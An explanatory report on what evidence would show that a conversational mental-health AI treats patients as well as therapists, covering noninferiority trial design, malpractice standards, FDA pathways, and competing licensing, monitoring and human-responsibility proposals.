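# Demonstrating That a Conversational AI Meets a Clinical Standard of Care

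## What has to be shown, and to whom

A counseling AI is software that converses freely with a person to treat or relieve a mental health condition, most often depression or anxiety. Older therapy apps lead the user through fixed lessons and exercises, whereas a counseling AI lets the user type or say anything and composes a new reply each time, usually with a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Makers, clinicians and regulators disagree about what evidence would show that such a system treats patients no worse than human clinicians do.

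Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to a November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from the U.S. Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. The figure matches a national survey described in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026). Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI* (2026) reports that 19.2% of the survey's 1,009 respondents had turned to a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The survey did not separate chatbots built for therapy from general ones, and asking for advice is much less than being in treatment. The figure therefore indicates the size of the demand but does not show how many people use a counseling AI in the strict sense.

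Suppose now that a company announces that its counseling AI treats moderate depression as well as a therapist does. The announcement may contain three claims:

- Equal improvement: patients' depression lifts as much, on average, as it would with a therapist.
- Competent conduct: in each conversation the software does what a competent clinician would do. It asks about suicide when the user hints at it, for example, and it does not agree with a delusion.
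- No more serious harm: suicide attempts, hospital admissions and deaths are no more frequent than under a therapist's care.

The company could be right about improvement, conduct or serious harm and still be wrong about another of the three. If ten of 1,000 patients got such bad replies in a crisis that they ended up ten points worse on a depression scale, the group's average would move by a tenth of a point, which no ordinary trial would detect. Software could also follow the textbook in every session and help hardly anyone. And competent conduct does not guarantee safety, since patients of excellent therapists sometimes attempt suicide. Symptom scores from a trial are evidence about improvement, expert reading of transcripts about conduct, and counts of rare events among very many patients about serious harm.

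### Standard of care in a trial and in court

People discussing the company's claim will soon use the phrase "standard of care", which has two meanings. In a clinical trial, it is the usual treatment that the comparison group receives, which might be weekly sessions with a psychologist, a prescription from a family doctor, or in some places little more than a referral. In law, it is the care a reasonable clinician would give in the circumstances, and a clinician who falls short of it and injures a patient is liable for malpractice. The two meanings were closer for most of the twentieth century, but the legal one has come to concern what patients ought to get rather than what they usually get.

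Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, traces the change. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury may find a defendant careless even if everyone in the trade does the same thing. But courts held that a physician who followed customary practice was not negligent, reasoning that lay jurors could not judge medicine and that doctors could be trusted to put patients first. In 2017, the Wisconsin Supreme Court even affirmed a decision under which customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

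Other states had been dropping the rule for decades. By Peters's count, twelve jurisdictions had expressly rejected reliance on custom by 2000 and nine more had endorsed a "reasonable physician" test, together about 40% of the states. Even where custom still governed on paper, trial judges often let experts testify that care was or was not acceptable, partly because nobody knew what fraction of doctors did a given thing. (Peters advised the drafters of the new rule and favors it, so his reading of doubtful states may lean that way.)

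The new rule comes from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. Its "restatements" summarize the common law and sometimes encourage small changes to it. Courts cite them often but need not follow them. In 2024 its members approved the first restatement devoted to medical malpractice. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) quotes section 5, which measures a clinician against what comparable providers in a comparable situation regard as competent. Customary practice is still evidence of competent care, but a jury may find that the custom itself falls short. Under section 6, a patient normally needs a qualified expert to prove that the clinician failed to meet the standard. Following an authoritative body's guideline supports the clinician's defense, but departing from one does not by itself establish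 a breach.

The change is modest. The drafters declined to go as far as *Helling v. Carey*, which they call anomalous. In that 1974 case, the Washington Supreme Court found an ophthalmologist negligent for not testing a 32-year-old for glaucoma, although the specialty did not screen patients under 40. The abstract reproduced in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) warns physicians that many courts will, for now, still rely heavily on prevailing practice.

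A good trial result therefore does not settle the legal side of the company's claim. If the AI matches usual care at clinics where usual care is poor, it has met the standard of care in the trial sense. That would be a weak defense in court, because the comment to section 5 that Peters quotes rules out the excuse that many other providers give similarly deficient care. A court also looks at one patient and one set of conversations, so a good average does not excuse a reply that no competent clinician would have given.

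It is unclear, though, whether a court would apply section 5 to a software maker. The drafters wrote for clinicians and medical institutions, and a patient harmed by software might well sue under product liability law instead. If a court did apply section 5, the company's advertising could count against it, since the relevant circumstances include what a provider has told the public about its level of skill. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to put responsibility for such devices on the companies that make them.

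### What "not worse" means in a trial

Equal improvement is the easiest of the three claims to quantify. Trials of treatment for depression commonly use the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on which patients rate how often nine symptoms have bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals run from 0 to 27, with higher scores indicating worse symptoms, and 10 to 14 conventionally counts as moderate depression. The GAD-7 does the same for anxiety with seven questions and a range of 0 to 21. Both are self-reports that take a few minutes and need no clinician. One PHQ-9 question covers thoughts of death or self-harm, but the total doesn't measure how often serious harm happens. Neither questionnaire measures how the therapist or the software behaved.

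No trial can prove that two treatments are exactly equal, because every measured difference carries some uncertainty. Investigators therefore test for noninferiority, meaning that the new treatment is not worse than the established one by more than a margin fixed before the trial. With a margin of 2 PHQ-9 points, for example, the new treatment could lower scores by up to 2 points less than the established one and still count as noninferior. That number is only an illustration, and deriving a defensible margin from earlier trials is a separate problem.

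Suppose 320 people with moderate depression are randomly assigned, 160 to the AI and 160 to therapists. After twelve weeks, the investigators subtract the therapist group's average score from the AI group's, so a positive difference means the AI's patients are worse off. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. With n patients in each group and a standard deviation of s points, the interval extends about 1.96 × s × √(2/n) on either side of the measured difference. For s = 5.5 and n = 160, that is 1.2 points.

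| Observed difference | 95% confidence interval | Read against a margin of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | −0.8 to 1.6 | Noninferiority shown: even the worst plausible loss is under 2 points |
| 3.5 | 2.3 to 4.7 | Noninferiority not shown, and the AI is worse by more than the margin |
| 1.0 | −0.2 to 2.2 | Inconclusive: the true loss may be under 2 points or over |

The burden of proof lies with whoever makes the claim, so an inconclusive result does not support the company. It is also the result most open to misreporting. Because the interval from −0.2 to 2.2 includes zero, an ordinary significance test finds no significant difference between the AI and the therapists. A press release could truthfully say so, and most readers would conclude that the two performed equally.

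A nonsignificant difference means only that the confidence interval includes zero, and in a small trial that interval is wide. With 20 patients in each group, it extends about 3.4 points to either side of the observed difference. If the AI's patients ended 2.5 points worse, the interval would run from −0.9 to 5.9. The difference would be nonsignificant, but the data would be compatible with a loss of nearly six points, more than the whole width of the moderate band. If failing to find a difference were enough to pass, a company would do best to run the smallest trial allowed. In a large trial, an AI can be noninferior to therapists and still significantly worse than them, so it would be generous to say that it did "as well as a therapist." This would happen with 650 patients in each group and an observed difference of 0.8, because the interval would run from 0.2 to 1.4, entirely above zero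 and below the margin.

In principle, the same reasoning applies to serious harm, with a rate of events in place of a score. But serious harm is rare enough that a trial of 320 people will usually have too few events to distinguish one rate from another.

### Who decides

Device regulators, payers, courts and licensing bodies each judge some part of the company's claim, and none of them judges all of it.

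In the United States, the FDA looks for a reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective for its intended use, meaning what the maker offers it for, to whom and in what setting. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, describes its approach to mental health software. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, for which the maker demonstrates safety and effectiveness independently. A device of low or moderate risk can get 510(k) clearance if it is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market, or De Novo classification if no similar device exists. Because there is no authorized chatbot to compare it with, a counseling AI would probably need De Novo classification or premarket approval.

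None of these pathways requires a comparison with a clinician. Because patients in behavioral health studies improve so much on placebo, FDA expects a randomized trial, typically with a sham or active control that resembles the device but lacks its therapeutic element. A company could therefore win authorization by showing that its product outperforms a sham app. That would show that the product works, but not whether it works as well as a therapist.

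Payers (insurers and public programs) have more reason to care about the comparison with human care, since they may have to choose between paying for software and paying for a therapist's time. They do not always wait for the FDA. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) describes a pilot called TEMPO, under which the FDA plans to let selected digital devices into a program of the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency without enforcing the usual device requirements. The FDA also plans to collect data on the devices while they are in use.

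Courts assess conduct after an injury, while licensing bodies assess competence before anyone practices. But licensing bodies license people, based on education, examinations and supervised work, and have no established route for software. Some states have started to legislate on AI therapy directly. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that some commentators would treat generative AI more like a health care provider than a device. That would bring FDA close to an area under state authority. After FDA (2026) asked for comment in August on how to regulate generative AI devices, Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reported doubts among legal experts about the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

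### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

FDA has authority over the product only if it is a medical device. The statutory definition of a device includes articles "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in their cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention. In 2016 Congress excluded software meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle, if that purpose is unrelated to disease. Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance revised in January, a wellness product must pose a low risk and make only wellness claims. It may mention a chronic condition only to say that healthy choices may help reduce the risk of the condition or help the user live well with it.

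FDA exercises enforcement discretion for some products that fall between wellness products and fully regulated devices. These products may be devices, but the agency does not currently intend to enforce the rules for them. They include software that helps people manage a condition themselves without providing specific treatment or treatment suggestions. The table applies these policies to mental health software, and all but the last row follow FDA's examples.

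| What the maker offers | Position under FDA policy |
| --- | --- |
| Music to relax and manage stress | Not a device |
| A log of sleep, work and exercise that may help the user live well with anxiety | Rules not enforced, if the risk is low |
| A "skill of the day" for a patient with a diagnosed psychiatric condition | Device, rules not enforced |
| Help in treating an anxiety disorder | Outside the wellness policy |
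| Treatment of moderate depression as well as a therapist provides it | Outside the wellness policy |

The company's announcement fails on the word "treats" alone, and its comparison with a therapist probably fails too. FDA guidance excludes products whose labeling or advertising includes "claims of clinical equivalence", but that phrase appears in a passage written mainly for wearable sensors, and whether it covers chatbots is open to interpretation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the guidance as a whole does not specifically address AI products.

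Two companies could sell nearly the same conversation under different rules, depending on how they word their claims. A company that says its chatbot treats depression must show FDA a trial, while one that says its chatbot helps people handle stress has to show nothing unless the agency decides that the risk is not low or that the label is a pretense. FDA can consider more than the label, because intended use also covers a product's design and the circumstances in which the maker distributes it. A "stress" chatbot that scores users on the PHQ-9 and then takes them through twelve sessions of therapy for depression would be an obvious candidate for such scrutiny. General-purpose chatbots are harder for FDA to reach, since their makers do not offer them as treatment. The strongest claims therefore require the most evidence, and most of the young people in the 2025 survey may well have been using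 products that required none.

### What FDA has authorized so far

FDA has not authorized any counseling AI. GAO found in November 2026 that the agency had not granted marketing authorization to any chatbot for mental health care. Two months earlier, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and that none used generative AI. These statements are better evidence than FDA's public list of AI devices. FDA compiles the list largely by looking for AI-related terms in authorization documents and cautions that it is not comprehensive.

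Psychiatric software without free conversation has had more success with FDA. By November 2025, the agency had authorized fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI, for conditions including depression, anxiety disorders and insomnia. The most recent example is Motivista, a prescription smartphone program for adults with schizophrenia that FDA cleared in October 2026. It targets negative symptoms, such as low motivation and social withdrawal, and patients use it alongside clinician-managed care. *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that after 16 weeks, symptom scores had improved by 6.8 points with Motivista and by 4.2 points with a digital control app. The effect was real but fairly small (0.36 standard deviations). It was enough for clearance, but the trial provides no evidence about open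 dialogue or about how software compares with a therapist.

Two companies advertise that their mental health chatbots have an FDA designation that speeds up review, but GAO notes that the designation does not guarantee authorization. Limbic, whose AI voice agent delivers cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone, is taking part in the TEMPO pilot, so it can collect data from real patients without premarket authorization. MedTech Dive reports that FDA's device center has listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices among the documents it is preparing. Until that guidance comes out, a company that wants to claim parity with therapists has to guess what comparison, if any, FDA will expect.

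## Four views of what should count as evidence

FDA put the question to outside experts in November 2025, using a hypothetical product described in its *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). A health care provider prescribes a chatbot to a patient with major depressive disorder who keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try software. The chatbot runs on a large language model and imitates conversation with a human therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home. The label covers adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy.

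FDA then asked about versions with less and less supervision, and about younger patients. The table gives the committee's nonbinding advice on each, as recorded in FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

| Version of the device | What the committee advised |
| --- | --- |
| Prescription, for adults with diagnosed depression | A stronger comparison than a waiting list, few exclusions, outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, and a first stage under clinician oversight |
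| Over the counter, for people already diagnosed | Mild depression only, with evidence as strong as for supervised use and long-term safety data |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression with no clinician | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomized trials, and a way to stop or hand over when risk is high |
| The same, for several conditions related to sadness | A very high bar, since members rated this the riskiest of the over-the-counter versions |
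| Prescription, for patients aged 21 and under | Large pediatric trials involving child specialists, with continuous clinician oversight |

Committee members, invited experts and speakers in sixteen public presentations argued that day for four views of what should count as evidence. The trial view is that only a randomized comparison of patient outcomes between the software and clinicians is enough. The competence view is that software should be licensed much as people are, through examinations and supervised practice. The monitoring view is that software should be released earlier, under supervision, while its effects are carefully measured. The human-responsibility view is that none of this evidence would make software a clinician.

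Few people hold only one of these views. Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, told the committee that chatbots meant to replace or supplement therapists need efficacy trials. She also suggested clinician credentialing as a model for overseeing these chatbots.

### The trial view

Depressed patients often improve without effective treatment, so anyone who followed only a chatbot's users would credit the chatbot with that recovery. Random assignment solves this problem because natural recovery should be about equally common in the chatbot group and the comparison group. Those who favor trials add that any claim about how a chatbot compares with therapists requires a comparison group treated by therapists.

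In *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, the Zurich psychologist Kabrel (2025) objects to an inference that companies, journalists and even some researchers drew from a trial of a generative AI chatbot. The trial found that the chatbot reduced depression by about 0.8 standard deviations in eight weeks, a large effect, and they inferred that AI therapy might already be comparable to human therapy.

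An effect size depends on what the control group received. In an invented example, a chatbot's users improve by 6 points on the PHQ-9, with a standard deviation of 5.5. If people on a waiting list improve by 1.5 points, the effect is 0.82. If the control group instead talks to a friendly program that offers no therapy and improves by 4 points, the same chatbot's effect falls to 0.36. Kabrel proposes this kind of sham control. Participants in the eight-week trial knew what they were getting, and a fluent AI may have raised their hopes.

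Kabrel wants any claim of parity to rest on a noninferiority trial that compares the chatbot directly with therapists. Chatbot trials have mostly recruited motivated volunteers with mild to moderate symptoms, often online, and many followed them for only six to eight weeks. Patients in clinics may be sicker, have several conditions at once or arrive in a crisis, and therapy is partly meant to prevent relapse. Kabrel therefore also wants trials to recruit through ordinary clinics and follow patients for at least six to twelve months. A maker with evidence only for mild depression should limit its claims to mild depression.

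Kabrel rates human and AI therapy on eleven criteria. In his ratings, human therapy meets ten and AI therapy meets none, though he finds limited evidence for AI therapy on two. Neither had met the eleventh, a direct comparison under equivalent conditions, when he wrote in September 2025. Some of the ratings are generous to human therapy. Kabrel credits it with properly blinded studies, even though patients always know whether a therapist is in the room. Some of his criteria, such as deep change through the relationship with the therapist, go well beyond what trials usually measure.

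Consumer and patient advocates took a similar position before the committee. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted rigorous clinical trials for any AI therapy tool, and pointed to digital devices that FDA had cleared on limited evidence. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, said 510(k) clearance was inappropriate for these products and De Novo classification and premarket approval should both require randomized trials. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, worried that companion chatbots already serve as mental health support without evidence that they are safe or effective. She asked FDA to regulate them as devices and collect long-term data.

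Some committee members wanted a great deal of evidence. Ray Dorsey would require "years of safety data across thousands of individuals" before over-the-counter sale, because hundreds of thousands would use the device (Craven, 2025, *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*). John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, would assume the worst outcomes from each chatbot until it was shown to avoid them.

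The committee as a whole did not fully accept the trial view, however. It wanted a stronger comparison than a waiting list, but it did not ask for a group treated by therapists. The closest it came was to say that trials of an autonomous device may need to show that the device performs as well as one with human involvement. Torous thought the field still had to agree on a comparator, and he mentioned medication, a walk, and chatting with a bot about something unrelated to health.

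FDA's hypothetical patient has refused therapy, so the prescriber is choosing between the chatbot, a drug and no treatment. A trial comparing the chatbot with therapists would not help much with that decision, so therapists aren't the obvious comparator. A company that advertises parity with therapists would need such a trial, though.

### The competence view

Some people argue that conversational AI should be assessed the way therapists are, because a system that can discuss anything has more in common with a practitioner than with a medical device such as a pacemaker. Licensing boards judge new therapists on their education, examinations and supervised work. Nobody runs a randomized trial of each new therapist, and the boards never learn whether one therapist's patients recover faster than another's.

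Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, describes a proposal published in *JAMA Health Forum* by Bakul Patel, who works on digital health strategy and regulation at Google, and David Blumenthal of the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Under their proposal, generative AI would pass the certification examinations that clinicians take, work under expert supervision as medical residents do, and return for retraining and recertification. Patel and Blumenthal consider it infeasible to evaluate every possible interaction before approval, and they doubt that a premarket assessment could capture everything a tool will do once it is in use. They describe generative AI as "a novel form of intelligence, not a traditional medical device". Google has a commercial interest in how regulators classify such systems.

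Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel worked out a more concrete scheme in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, which *JAMA* published in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman explained it with the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians:

1. The AI takes all three parts of the U.S. Medical Licensing Examination and any relevant specialty examination. It has to score at or above the median of recent human candidates.
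2. It sees a set number of patients in the clinic while human clinicians review the cases.
3. It receives a license for a defined range of work in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician.
4. The license lasts one or two years, and monitoring continues throughout.

A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would run the system, and its certification would bind the states. Bergman proposes this because the country is short tens of thousands of clinicians. He argues that AI that helps physicians work faster could not make up the whole shortage, so software that can handle some care by itself is needed.

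Five months earlier, *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a similar arrangement, with more detail on what happens after licensing. In Penn LDI's published outline, each system is tested on updated benchmarks every year. Hospitals can withdraw a system's local privileges, and a "digital board" hears complaints and can put the system on probation, order a patch or revoke the license.

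FDA has shown some interest in the idea. Its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on which it sought comment in August 2026, raises the possibility of a "competency assessment" before sale. A law firm's summary, Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach for generative AI-enabled medical devices* (2026), describes the assessment as modeled conceptually on physician training. FDA's reasoning resembles Patel and Blumenthal's. Devices are usually tested on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the agency's concern that the range for generative AI may be too large for this method. The discussion paper states that it is not intended to set policy or evidence requirements.

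Bergman's example comes from primary care, and a counseling AI would need different requirements because the medical licensing examination does not test psychotherapy. Arean suggested that reviewers read transcripts or simulated conversations and also vet the development team. A written examination would exclude very few systems anyway. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the committee in 2025 that language models had already outperformed physicians on licensing examinations. He also cited work by Maxime Griot indicating that the models' answers often reflect test-taking skill more than reasoning. The supervised period would therefore have to provide most of the evidence, but Bergman's account does not specify how long it should last or what the pass mark should be.

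Examinations work for people partly because someone who has one skill usually has related ones. A psychologist who responds well to an openly suicidal patient in an examination can probably also handle one who only hints at suicidal thoughts. The same inference is risky for a language model. In *Should FDA require clinical licensure* (2026), an expert named McCoy uses the term "fragile frontier" to describe how a model may do extremely well on one test and fail abysmally on another.

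The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to broad claims of "competency" on related grounds. It recommends that the FDA evaluate particular tasks, such as gathering information from the patient or recognizing when to escalate, and establish where a system is unreliable. This seems a sensible change for a counseling AI, but it requires listing the tasks, a problem that licensing was supposed to avoid.

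In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* editorial, Rittenberg (2025) welcomes the flexibility of licensing but thinks some central regulation will probably remain necessary, because someone has to evaluate a model's potential for harm before release. Medical boards know how to license people, but Rittenberg acknowledges that it is still unclear whether anyone can build the equivalent expertise for AI.

### The monitoring view

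Supporters of the monitoring view think regulators should let patients use the software earlier, under supervision, and measure what happens to them. A company may replace the model behind its chatbot several times during a trial. Stanford Medicine (2025) notes that developers can update a sepsis-prediction algorithm weekly and that a generative model can change daily, so the tool may no longer exist in the same form when a traditional trial ends. The trial also studies one group of volunteers in one setting.

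They can also point out that many young Americans already ask chatbots for advice. Keeping a purpose-built counseling AI off the market for three years leaves them with general-purpose chatbots, and researchers learn little about the results. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, asked FDA to take this unregulated use into account and to support purpose-built systems with crisis pathways, human oversight and structured monitoring.

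Released software would also produce records that psychotherapy has never had. Thomas Maddox, a committee member who runs an innovation lab at the hospital group BJC HealthCare, pointed out that nobody routinely collects detailed information from counseling sessions around the country. He thought clinicians could use such data to learn what works and tailor therapy accordingly. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, told the committee that payers now expect real-world data in addition to trials, and that most digital tools have extremely low sustained use.

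The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) puts this view into draft legislation. It combines state licensing with a two-year provisional license, which the institute calls a sandbox. Companies would need patients' informed consent and insurance equivalent to malpractice cover, and patients would keep a right to human review. The institute argues that medical innovation has always come from "allowing supervised use, measuring outcomes, and adjusting standards".

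Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues are more cautious in a *Nature Medicine* article on autonomous AI agents. *Autonomous AI Agents in Healthcare* (2025), from their own institute, EKFZ for Digital Health in Dresden, describes an adaptive pathway that developers could volunteer for. Regulators would rely on real-world performance data and repeated updates instead of a single decision before sale, and could return a device to the ordinary route in cases of misconduct. The researchers consider such pathways the most realistic medium-term option and clinician-style qualification a long-term one. They doubt that sandboxes can support widespread use, because each one requires so much from the regulator.

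FDA's TEMPO pilot already lets selected companies collect data this way, and the agency asked for more ideas in its August paper. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, providers and device companies among the commenters. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants evidence requirements and postmarket controls to rise steadily with a device's risk instead of jumping at category lines. It also objects to treating a product as riskier merely because patients use it directly.

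The Chamber asks FDA for examples of when "shadow mode" would provide reliable enough evidence. In shadow mode, software runs alongside clinicians and produces answers that nobody acts on, so it poses no risk to patients. This suits an AI that reads scans better than one that gives therapy, because a patient in therapy responds to what the therapist has just said. Shadow mode can record what the software would have said next, but not how the patient would have responded or how the rest of the conversation would have gone.

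Industry is less enthusiastic about compulsory monitoring. When FDA asked in 2025 how to evaluate AI devices in use, AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, wanted a risk-based approach that builds on existing quality rules. MedTech Dive quotes its warning against "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements". 24x7's *AHA urges FDA to adopt risk-based oversight of AI-enabled medical devices* reports the American Hospital Association's concern that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff to monitor complex AI. These comments cover AI devices in general, and AdvaMed did not offer lighter monitoring in exchange for earlier release. Still, measurement after release can replace proof beforehand only if someone is required to do the measuring.

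Several speakers at the committee meeting wanted people other than the maker to do the testing. Two presenters from MIT, Celi and Hilel, would require companies to provide an interface that lets independent researchers test the current model, for instance by simulating a patient in crisis. Representatives of the consultancy Healthsperien asked for a national registry of outcomes. Jacobson disagreed, at least about routine testing, arguing that models change so quickly that developers must do it themselves, with FDA auditing the process.

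Zuckerman and Abrams were skeptical of the whole approach. Zuckerman thought it nearly impossible to evaluate constantly changing systems, especially with the FDA's limited resources. Abrams complained that the agency too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. He would require companies to analyze drift (change in a model's behavior over time) before authorization. Both accept the monitoring view's premise about changing software, but they see it as a reason to hold the product back.

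### The human-responsibility view

Holders of this view would deny that a counseling AI had become a therapist, or that it should work alone, even if a trial showed that its patients improved as much as therapists' patients do. They say care includes a person who is accountable for it, uses judgment when a case departs from the textbook, and has a relationship with the patient. Wayne Goodman, who chairs psychiatry at Baylor College of Medicine, said that if he prescribed a hypothetical chatbot, he would want regular reports on the patient, "because I'm the one who wrote the prescription".

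Some states have written a version of this view into law. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public or advertise it, expressly including therapy through internet-based AI. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, detect emotions or mental states, or produce treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed and approved. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation. The act exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

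Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, also from 2025, focuses on AI companies. It prohibits them from stating or implying that their systems can provide professional mental or behavioral health care, and from offering systems specifically programmed to do what would count as such care if a person did it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000. A narrower California law, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI products from using titles or wording that suggest a licensed health professional is providing the care.

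The Illinois act makes no exception for software that has done well in a trial, so a company could fully satisfy the trial view and still be unable to offer its product as therapy in the state. Whether federal authorization of a counseling AI would override such a ban is untested. Other states are more permissive about medical AI in general. Bergman's interviewer at Penn LDI mentioned a new Utah law that lets AI prescribe some drugs, and more than 250 state bills that affect the technology.

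Most professional bodies do not call for a permanent ban. The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence", meaning AI that supports a physician's judgment rather than replacing it. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports AMA chief executive John Whyte's reply to a *JAMA* article that suggested AI could deliver better care than doctors, even those who use AI. Whyte argued that medicine is more than a collection of tasks.

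The AMA's policy requests are less restrictive than that. According to *AMA urges federal oversight of AI* (2026), the AMA wants to stop chatbots from posing as licensed clinicians and from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions "without regulatory due diligence". That wording implies that a chatbot could treat patients after a proper review. The AMA likewise calls for a risk-based approach in its recommendations on FDA oversight of generative AI, to protect patients while supporting responsible innovation.

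The American Psychiatric Association sounded firmer before FDA's committee. Its representative, Brooke Trainum, said that AI models can never replicate the empathy and complexity of the relationship between patient and provider. She also said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment, and she asked for controlled research. Better trials could answer the second objection but not the first.

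The argument from relationship contains a similar ambiguity. Kabrel points out that therapy involves more than empathy and affirmation. Patients get angry with their therapists or feel misunderstood, and working through the rupture can be part of the cure, especially for people with personality disorders or a history of harmful relationships. If software can't do this, those patients should fare worse with it, and a long enough trial that included them could test whether they do. Omer Liran of Cedars-Sinai told the committee that even a superintelligent AI might not be able to replicate human connection and that he worried about losing it. I think he meant something different, since the loss of human connection might not appear in any score.

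Accountability is more a legal matter. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), on AI that prescribes drugs, describes how, when the AI only advises, the clinician's authority over the decision preserves accountability. Making the AI autonomous removes that safeguard by design. *From Algorithm to Bedside* adds that when a tool errs, responsibility is spread across the vendor, the institution and the clinician, and that the clinician is often exposed to liability that the manufacturer disclaims.

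Legislators could assign the responsibility differently. In Bressman and colleagues' licensing scheme, developers become liable as software gains autonomy in lower-risk work, while the supervising clinician and institution answer for higher-risk functions. The provider groups that Vaidya describes want developers to be responsible because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Andrew Trister of Verily, Alphabet's health technology company, told the committee that liability usually falls on whoever deploys the AI, since technology companies have no malpractice framework. He suggested that indemnification and insurers' methods of pricing risk could fill the gap. Abrams worried that FDA authorization might instead give companies a defense when injured patients sue.

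Putting a clinician in charge does not guarantee much either. Chevon Rariy, another committee member, considers human oversight important but told Craven that it is unrealistic to ask burnt-out clinicians to audit every output. Liran asked how regulators could stop companies from meeting a "human in the loop" rule with too few humans. Chase Chick, whose company has licensed counselors step in when its app detects possible abuse or danger, replied that the rules must require enough clinicians for the number of users and hold the license holders accountable. Without a staffing requirement, a company could comply by having one therapist nominally watch 5,000 conversations, which would do little to serve the rule's purpose.

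The committee also worried about fairness. If autonomous software goes mainly to underserved patients while others keep their therapists, it could widen access but also create a second class of care. Someone with no prospect of seeing a therapist may reasonably prefer that care to none.

### Where the views part

Part of this dispute is about values. No experiment will show whether a patient is owed a human being who answers for the treatment. Much of the rest turns on questions that evidence can at least narrow:

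- How much benefit could patients lose before the AI counts as worse than a therapist? The trial view needs a defensible number, and it is not obvious that earlier trials of psychotherapy can supply one.
- How have patients fared when investigators compared software with human therapists? If good comparisons already exist, the complaint that trials are too slow loses some of its force.
- Do symptom scores reveal enough about serious harm? If they don't, even a well-run trial of a few hundred people leaves Dorsey's demand for years of safety data unanswered.
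- Does skill that experts see in a conversation predict that the patient will get better? The competence view assumes so, for software as well as for people.
- Can any set of test conversations represent the ones that patients will actually have? Patel and Blumenthal doubt it, and their doubt may apply to licensing examinations too.
- Does a result for one version of the software hold for the next? The monitoring view gains most if it does not.
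- Can monitoring after release detect harm in time, and separate harm that the software caused from harm that would have happened anyway? Unless it can, early release exposes patients to risk without producing the knowledge that was supposed to justify it.

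## Choosing the noninferiority margin

The choice of margin can decide whether a trial passes. In the first row of the earlier table, the confidence interval ran from −0.8 to 1.6 points, so the trial passes with a margin of 2 and fails with a margin of 1. Since the company running the trial usually proposes the margin, the proposal needs a justification that a skeptic can check.

FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) sets out a method for choosing the margin. FDA's drug and biologics centers issued this guidance, which is nonbinding even for drugs, while the device center would review a counseling AI. But the guidance's reasoning applies just as well to therapy.

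### From past trials to a margin

Imagine that patients in both groups improve by 6 points. The AI and the therapists may both have helped, or both groups may have recovered on their own. A trial with only these two groups cannot distinguish the two possibilities, so investigators have to borrow evidence from older trials that compared therapy with a control condition, such as a waiting list. FDA's method has three steps:

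1. Pool the older randomized trials and estimate how much better the established treatment did than the control condition.
2. Take the conservative end of the 95% confidence interval around that estimate. This is M1, the whole effect that investigators assume the established treatment will have in the new trial.
3. Decide how much of M1 patients must keep. The largest acceptable loss is M2, which becomes the trial's margin.

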